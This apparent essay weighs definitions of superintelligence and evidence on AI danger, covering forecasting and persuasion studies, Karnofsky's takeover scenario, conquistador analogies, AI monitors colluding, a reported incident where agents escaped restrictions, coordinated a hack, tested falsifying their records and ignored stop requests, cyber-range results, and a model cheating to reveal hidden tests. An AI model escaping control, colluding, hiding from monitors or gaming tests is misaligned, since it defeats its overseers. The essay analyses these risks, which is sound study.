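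Political forecasting is an example. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described long-term political forecasting as simply impossible, because experts had done no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Philip Tetlock, whose research they were citing, then ran a forecasting tournament and found people who were consistently good at it. The tournament used the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect. If a forecaster gave probability p to the outcome that happened, the score on a yes-or-no question is

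2 × (1 − p)²,

so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. By the end of the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, had a score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. That is like giving the right answer 65% instead of 57%. They also forecast events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others forecast events 100 days ahead.

The tournament shows that a task can have room for improvement that a whole profession has missed. It doesn't fully refute Kahneman and Klein, because its questions were about fairly near events, such as whether North Korea would test a missile by a certain date.

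Sotala gives reasons to think machines could go further. People's mental simulations seem to hold only about three causes and six steps, whereas a computer model can hold thousands of variables. A machine could investigate several explanations at once and correct its model when a prediction failed. Human brains are also limited by things unrelated to the value of intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal, and it would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out exactly where those limits fall. The benefits don't seem to run out within the human range. In a long-running study of gifted young people, 19% of those selected as being in the top 1 in 10,000 went on to earn patents, compared with 3.8% of those in the lowest quarter of the top 1%.

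The argument is persuasive about learning in general but weaker about forecasting. Sotala himself thinks the superforecasters probably didn't consider many more factors than everyone else, so it isn't clear how much a model with thousands of variables would add. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.07, although the questions may have been easier. A perfect score is 0, so nobody could have improved on that by more than 0.07. Even someone who knew that an event had exactly a 5% chance of happening would score 0.095 on average, so the superforecasters were probably close to the best possible score on many of the questions.

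Sotala concludes that no AI could work out a complete plan for taking over the world in advance, but that an AI could adapt to events faster than its opponents. Its advantage, like that of the pinball experts, would come from reacting well.

### Two predictions about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world mental tasks resemble chess, where machines are far ahead because people calculate too slowly. They think outcomes in other tasks are often so random that people already perform close to the best possible level. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their essay, including what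 it describes as the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

So far their forecasting prediction has held. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters. The institute's straight-line projection had the models matching superforecasters by mid-2027. The reply treats this as evidence that the prediction is already failing, but the models would also draw level if the best human forecasters were at the ceiling. The test is whether the models keep improving after that.

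Results on persuasion are more surprising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, that compared AI models with human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

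The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an earlier persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
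| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over debaters in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, although the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, four below the AI average in those experiments.

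The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length. Debaters typically wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second before the researchers slowed it to 92 seconds and limited it to about 55 words. The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims in each conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

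The room above human performance therefore depends on how the task is defined. At human speed, these models were no better than a coached debater, either because that is the ceiling for the task or because the models weren't good enough. Without a speed limit, there was clearly room above every expert. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant in most areas, although they could point out that the advantage from speed also has a limit. The AI used about 50 words per claim, so tripling its claims again would take well over 5,000 words, more than most people could read in a 14-minute chat.

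In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3p compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by 6.6p. But this result doesn't test the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, since many people give to charity willingly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* mentions suicides linked to chatbots, but these cases don't show whether an AI is better than a person at causing such harm.

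The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. There may be a low limit on how much a single chat can permanently change someone's mind, whoever is writing. Nobody has yet tested whether many conversations with the same AI would have a lasting effect. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

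### What a definition has to specify

The rule that lets a system qualify by playing noughts and crosses perfectly also applies to intractable tasks, such as predicting a fair coin toss, where any guess is already optimal. This creates a problem for tests that count domains. Suppose a list has 100 domains, 20 of them intractable, and a machine greatly exceeds people in 70 of the other 80. The machine passes 70% of the list if the intractable domains count as failures and 90% if they count as passes, though the extra 20 points don't reflect any greater ability. Leaving the intractable domains out gives 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, which is the most informative figure.

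Testers would then need evidence that a task is intractable. Otherwise, a company that wanted to avoid a ban could claim that its system had failed to beat people only because nothing could do better. The failure of experts isn't enough evidence, as political forecasting showed. The calculation for pinball is much better evidence because it applies to any intelligence, but few tasks have a comparable calculation.

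The definition must also specify conditions such as how quickly each side may work and what tools it may use, since a change in speed turned a clear AI win at persuasion into a tie. Where possible, it should describe tasks by their results. For example, "limit the damage from hurricanes" leaves far more room above human performance than "predict where hurricanes will be in a month", and it is closer to what people care about.

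A careful definition could therefore require a system to match the best people on every cognitive task, and to far exceed them wherever someone has shown that this is possible. Under that definition, the donation experiment would be a good reason to require a large margin at fundraising by text, but nobody has yet given a comparable reason for election forecasting.

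## Whether an AI far below the limits could be dangerous

A system can fail every demanding test for superintelligence and still do a great deal of damage. Writers on AI risk have different kinds of damage in mind, so it helps to separate three levels of harm:

- *Accident*: an AI system does damage that nobody intended, and people can still stop it and repair most of the damage.
- *Catastrophe*: thousands of people or more die, or the economic losses are on a similar scale, but people still run the world afterwards.
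- *Loss of human control*: people can no longer stop or correct AI systems, even if they all want to.

An AI needs very little intelligence to cause an accident. The developers already set their thresholds for hacking and virology on the assumption that one dangerous skill could be enough for a catastrophe, because a human user can supply the malice and the other skills. Loss of control differs in kind from such a catastrophe, because it could happen without any deaths. People disagree most about how capable a system must be to take control.

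### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no cleverer than people could take control of the world. He sets aside the question of why they would try. He asks the reader to suppose that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether the attempt would succeed. By "defeat" he means that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has five steps:

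1. A company trains an AI that can do roughly anything a person could do while working remotely at a computer.
2. Training the AI takes far more computation than running it, so the company can run a huge number of copies on the same machines.
3. The copies earn money and find ways to use computers more efficiently, and both allow more copies to run.
4. Some of the copies find a place to run where people can't switch them off.
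5. From there they gather enough allies, equipment and weapons to overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky takes his figures for the second step from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and gets several hundred million copies running for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The calculation is

copies = training computation / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year).

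If training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, for example, the answer is

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million.

The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Forethought's figures of 10²⁹ operations to train a model and 10¹⁵ a second for a brain give only 3.2 million copies, which is more like the workforce of a very large company than a rival to humanity. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the number would reach 320 million two years later, but people would have had that time to notice a problem.

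The fourth step is the most speculative. Karnofsky suggests that the systems could recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their assigned work. They might behave well for years and act only when they could win, as rebels often do. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that AI has no body, but AI systems run on machines that people own and supply with power, and we couldn't cut off the electricity on another planet.

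Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could dominate. Karnofsky replies that having many systems doesn't help if they side with one another against people. That is true, but his conclusion about loss of control then depends heavily on his starting assumption that the systems would cooperate.

### The conquistadors

In an online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI strongly superior to people on only "one or two dimensions" might have a decisive advantage. They point out that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small leads in science, technology and planning to dominate others with much the same brains, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example.

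An advantage in a single ability could make an AI dangerous only if that ability brings power over others, as designing weapons or breaking into computers can. Stockfish, for example, is far better than any person at chess and threatens nobody. The AI must also extend its lead faster than others can copy it, and its weaknesses elsewhere mustn't cancel the advantage.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the same conquests to argue that a group can take over without having more power than everyone else combined. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops when he attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, and Kokotajlo puts the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors.

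But Cortés also had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish made up about 1% of his army. He won by leading a revolt against the Aztecs, and Spain later betrayed the allies and took over the whole region. This makes the case a weaker example of superior technology beating superior numbers, but it may make it more relevant to AI, because Karnofsky's scenario also relies on human allies. However, Cortés needed peoples who already wanted to rebel, and he had to negotiate, fight and adapt for two years, which took a wide range of abilities rather than one or two.

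Smallpox also killed many people on all sides. One critic of the comparison argues that disease was the main reason the Aztecs fell, since it had wrecked their army's chain of command. Defenders point to Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who had similar success around the Indian Ocean without help from European diseases. The critic replies that Afonso mostly took trading ports and didn't conquer whole civilisations.

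Kokotajlo warned in 2020 that he wasn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. By the time of his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he had read several history books and hadn't changed his overall opinion. His cases are good evidence against the simple rule, because Cortés clearly didn't start with more power than the Aztecs and his future allies combined, but they are poor evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because Kokotajlo chose successful ones.

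The size of the lead also matters. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army, which has a lead of two centuries. If AI systems advanced technology ten times faster than everyone else, they would gain nine years on their rivals each year and need about 22 years to build a 200-year lead. At 100 times the speed, they would need about two years. A moderately superhuman system might therefore have to stay ahead for a long time while keeping others from copying its work.

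### Problems that arrive early

In their 2016 wiki article on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and his co-editors expected most problems of AI alignment to appear before full superintelligence. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They wrote that assuming an AI is superintelligent is usually enough for such a problem to arise, but rarely necessary.

An AI far below the limits of intelligence could be dangerous because each problem it might cause depends on a particular ability. For example, to hide a forbidden action, a system needs to know what its overseers check, but it doesn't need to be better than people at chemistry. The evidence so far supports this view. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR report in May 2026 documented 44 cases in which AI agents from several companies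 deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, and some invented results or tried to cover their tracks.

These cases show that AI systems can misbehave without being superintelligent, but most of the cases were accidents or near-accidents. They also give developers a chance to study problems and test solutions before AI systems become powerful.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that can't kill its testers operates under different conditions from one that can. They compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. In a review of their book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks why there should be such a sharp division between the two conditions. In an online debate about MIRI's position, one sceptic noted that a machine built in America usually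 works in Australia, so a change of setting doesn't by itself make failure likely.

If a weak system behaves well only because it can't yet get away with behaving badly, its good test results are little evidence of how a stronger version will behave. Otherwise, there is much less reason to expect a sudden failure. The sceptic thought that takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years with roughly human-level AI before wildly superhuman AI arrived. That is only a personal estimate, but even Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters agree that a slower transition would give safety researchers a better chance.

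### Intelligence and power

Kraus's main objection is that intelligence isn't the same as power. The book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus argues that each step depends on people being careless. Better security would make it harder for Sable to copy itself or use a laboratory, and its developers ignore a clear warning when it begins to think in a language they can't interpret. Kraus also finds it implausible that nobody would suspect AI of causing a plague in a world where AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

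He accepts that a superintelligence could speed up science by simulating experiments and getting more out of existing data. But he doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could easily invent microscopic factories that copy themselves, as Sable does after improving itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give institutions a larger role. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them, and expect the economic and social effects to take decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. They also expect accidents and misuse, and recommend making society more resilient to catastrophes. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to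 be an ordinary technology.

Slow adoption of AI is a good reason to expect slow economic change, and it also limits how many robots, factories and weapons AI systems would control. It offers less protection against a system that breaks into computers, because the victim doesn't have to adopt AI to be attacked.

AI's physical dependence on people is a more direct obstacle. The Live Science opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out that AI needs electricity, cooling, specialised chips and technicians, and that cutting off any of these would usually stop it. A real superintelligence might see that destroying its own industrial support would be self-defeating. This is a strong argument against an AI that kills everyone soon after it appears. But a system that depended on people could still try to control them, and Karnofsky expects people to go on building data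 centres because AI is profitable. Although the piece doubts the disaster stories, it also argues that the most worrying systems may be incomplete intelligences with narrow objectives, so it agrees that danger doesn't require the cleverest system.

### How hard the dangerous technologies are

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) divides the usual forecast of rapid change into two claims. The first is that AI will leave human experts far behind soon after it automates AI research. Epoch AI thinks this is quite plausible, or at least sees no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it. The second is that enough of these systems could build molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years. Hardly anyone has checked this claim, because few people have worked out how hard such technologies are to develop.

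Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. Engineers have sometimes done similar work well in advance. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

Estimating what many human-level AI systems could do doesn't require a detailed model of superintelligence. If a billion AI systems, each as good as the top human experts, could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the human-level systems couldn't, people would at least know that they disagree about what extra intelligence adds.

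The bottlenecks differ between the levels of harm. A catastrophe could come from technology that already exists, such as known pathogens or nuclear weapons, so AI wouldn't need to invent anything. A lasting takeover that didn't depend on human workers would need power stations, chip factories and robots to run them. Epoch AI mentions one estimate of how fast these could grow. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, a one-megawatt system would grow to about a gigawatt in 40 weeks:

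1 megawatt × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 megawatts.

The calculation assumes abundant robots, which an AI without an industrial base wouldn't have. The need for physical work is therefore a much greater obstacle to a permanent takeover than to a deadly attack.

### Defenders with AI of their own

By the time a superintelligence exists, people could have billions of capable AI agents working for them. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast models to read other systems' memories, messages and outputs and report signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people couldn't control these agents' goals reliably enough to count on their loyalty, so the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude us. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this.

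The answer depends on how similar the monitors are. Suppose 50 AI systems learn of a plot, and each has only a 10% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them stay silent is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

But if they are copies of one model that reason in nearly the same way, the chance could be close to 90%. Models with different training would make better monitors than more copies of the same model.

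Defenders may also have worse AI than attackers, and a rule that makes misuse harder can also weaken the defence. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the company could not use the leading OpenAI or Anthropic models to defend itself and used Chinese ones instead. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' hacking abilities before release. Nvidia responded by forming an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools, though Platformer sees it mostly as a lobbying effort.

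### Critics who grant half the case

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for us to live would probably kill us. It compares people trying to contain a superintelligence to small children trying to trick their parents. A five-year-old with superglue all over their hands doesn't realise how easily an adult can work out what happened. This is a persuasive example of how much a large difference in planning ability matters, and the adult is nowhere near the limits of intelligence.

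But the reviewer thinks the book hardly defends two other premises. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to pursue its own long-term goals. The other is that there is no point in waiting for further warning signs. The reviewer expects current projects to produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects but far from it in general, and still thinks no company should be trying to build a general superintelligence.

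If the first premise is wrong, a brilliant system that only answers questions would leave people in control, although someone could use its answers to cause a catastrophe. A less brilliant system that pursued its own goals for months might be harder to control. Nearness to the limits of intelligence would then be a poor guide to danger, because a system's goals and independence would matter more.

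Kraus also finds Yudkowsky's confidence premature, noting that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. But Kraus thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths.

Some people in the industry describe the danger in terms of much more capable systems. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that people could lose control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He also warned about AI that improves itself without constraints. That process could begin with a system only about as good as people at AI research, so his warning also applies to systems near human level.

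### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI agents acting without permission is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products. OpenAI called the result an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

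OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

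Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a separate inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They mainly studied events from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

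The agents were stuck on a difficult test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had quickly found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but their reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

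The agents divided up the work, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. Some also tested ways to falsify records of their actions, although Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. But agents sometimes blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

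The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that people have made too much of this. He says OpenAI built a system to hack into computers and then tested it carelessly, so there was no rogue agent and nothing fundamentally surprising. He is right that the test encouraged hacking and that OpenAI's precautions were poor. But he wrote before the August reports, and hacking ability alone doesn't explain why hundreds of agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart worked together on goals nobody had given them. His explanation also supports the view that AI can cause serious harm without malice or superintelligence.

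The attack counts as an accident under the three levels of harm. Nobody died, and OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model, but it took time. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was.

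Nobody claims that these systems were superintelligent, and CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* mentioned the attack while noting that nobody has achieved superintelligence. The attack is some evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems might cooperate without permission. But it involved 1,200 agents, while he imagines hundreds of millions, and they were trying to pass a test. They had no weapons and didn't try to establish a permanent base or build up an income. Nothing they did shows that they could have defeated even one government.

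Cotra, one of the investigators, is more worried. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. Those agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while staff handed over more and more work. Governments and armed forces might eventually depend on the same systems.

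Cotra's 50% figure describes how far along a path to takeover the attack feels to her, not the chance of a takeover. The later steps depend on people continuing to hand over work and failing to find the hidden group. But nothing in this path requires AI near the limits of intelligence, and each step would make the next one easier. She also warns that the next attempt may be harder to see, because these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

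Outsiders can't yet judge how well OpenAI would stop another attempt. The independent inquiry didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, or the agents' activity in the company's systems after 13 July. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

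## Whether high benchmark scores are evidence of danger

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study what the agents had already done. Developers and regulators usually have to judge a model's danger before it has harmed anyone, mostly from test scores. A high score may mean that the model could do the same to a real target. It may also come from a generous scoring rule or a task unlike anything outside the test.

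### A simulated break-in

Some tests closely resemble the harmful act. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking over the whole network requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in April 2026. A later version of the model did better and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6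 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
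| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The models began Zero Energy with network access but no passwords, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

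A model can solve Zero Energy only by breaking into a network, whereas it could pass a written exam on hacking by remembering textbooks. The result is therefore much better evidence of danger than most benchmark scores. The test still differed from a real attack. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines.

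Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Both can be true because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. The test is strong evidence about those networks but weaker evidence about a bank with a good security team.

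AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it could improve on them.

### Extending the trend

METR's time horizon turns many test results into one number that forecasters can follow over the years. METR fits a curve to a model's results on software tasks, showing how its success rate falls as the tasks take skilled people longer. One simple form is

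success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply the curve falls. At t = h, the model succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do 12 hours of human work.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AISI applies a similar method to hacking tasks but requires 80% success. In February it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. The similar rates suggest that the pace isn't specific to one set of tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later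 performed well above AISI's trend.

A steady trend can help defenders prepare for a kind of attack before any model has carried it out. Suppose the attack takes experts 100 hours and the current horizon is 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 100 hours in about a year.

The AI Futures Project extends METR's trend to forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers. Its forecasters accept that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability, but they think METR's is the best one available for this purpose. They also think that extending trends has a better record than intuition alone.

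However, predicting a date from the trend also requires guessing which horizon would be long enough to replace the programmers and how much AI will speed up its own development. The project's earlier model put the median date for full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, while the December 2025 model put it in 2032. The forecasters attribute most of the change to how they model AI's help with research.

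The latest points on the trend are also the least certain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to show where it would fail. An increase from 3 hours to 12 in the six months after GPT-5 means the figure doubled every three months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, each doubling took about eight months, and if it is 66 hours, each took about six weeks. Two-year forecasts based on those rates would differ enormously.

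### What a pass and a fail are worth

Even an imperfect test can help to rule danger out. Suppose that 10% of new models have a certain dangerous ability, and that 95% of those models pass a test. The test is also fairly easy for harmless models, and 60% of them pass. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 95 of those pass, while 540 of the 900 harmless models pass too. The chance that a model is dangerous is therefore

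after a pass: 95 / (95 + 540) ≈ 15%
after a fail: 5 / (5 + 360) ≈ 1.4%.

Consider a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a benchmark that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass. A pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous to only 15%, because dangerous models are just 1.6 times as likely as harmless ones to pass. A fail lowers it to about 1.4%, because harmless models are 8 times as likely as dangerous ones to fail.

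Low scores on tests of general skill are often better evidence of safety than high scores are of danger, because the skill is necessary for the danger but not sufficient. A model must be able to program to automate AI research, but plenty of good programmers couldn't run a laboratory. METR has used time horizons, the length of task a model completes about half the time, to argue that a model is safe. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model unlikely to pose a danger by automating AI research or by copying itself and surviving without permission. A model that fails about half of tasks that take people just under three hours probably can't carry out research projects that last for weeks.

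Passing more tests of the same kind adds little evidence of danger. Three passes would raise the chance of danger from 10% to about 31% if they were independent, but a model that does well on one programming benchmark usually does well on the next for the same reason.

A more specific test changes the result completely. If only 2% of harmless models could pass, a pass would raise the chance of danger to

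95 / (95 + 18) ≈ 84%.

Zero Energy is closer to this kind of test. A model without knowledge of how to attack a secure network would be very unlikely to solve it, even with the head start from the router.

### One model, several scores

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on whether a model passed. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and couldn't settle on a number because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

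| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is that high because METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, which left it with no data on several long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

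How to score cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure. Someone worried about hacking should be less quick to discard it, since finding a hole in a test environment is a kind of hacking. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore leave out some of the evidence most relevant to that worry.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory and tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzle games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that let it use special features, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that even a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the complexity of the real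 world.

The neutral harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but anyone assessing danger should pay more attention to the higher score if an attacker could get or build the harness that produced it.

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, found faulty tasks. Such faults can make a score understate or overstate ability. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer, a perfect programmer scores 95%, while a model that scores 98% has probably learned the expected answers to some of those tasks.

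### Novices in a laboratory

The best check on a benchmark is to measure the harm it stands for, or something safe that closely resembles it. For example, leading models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and biological knowledge, which raised the fear that they could help beginners make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this concern with beginners in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

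The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who scored the results didn't know who had used AI.

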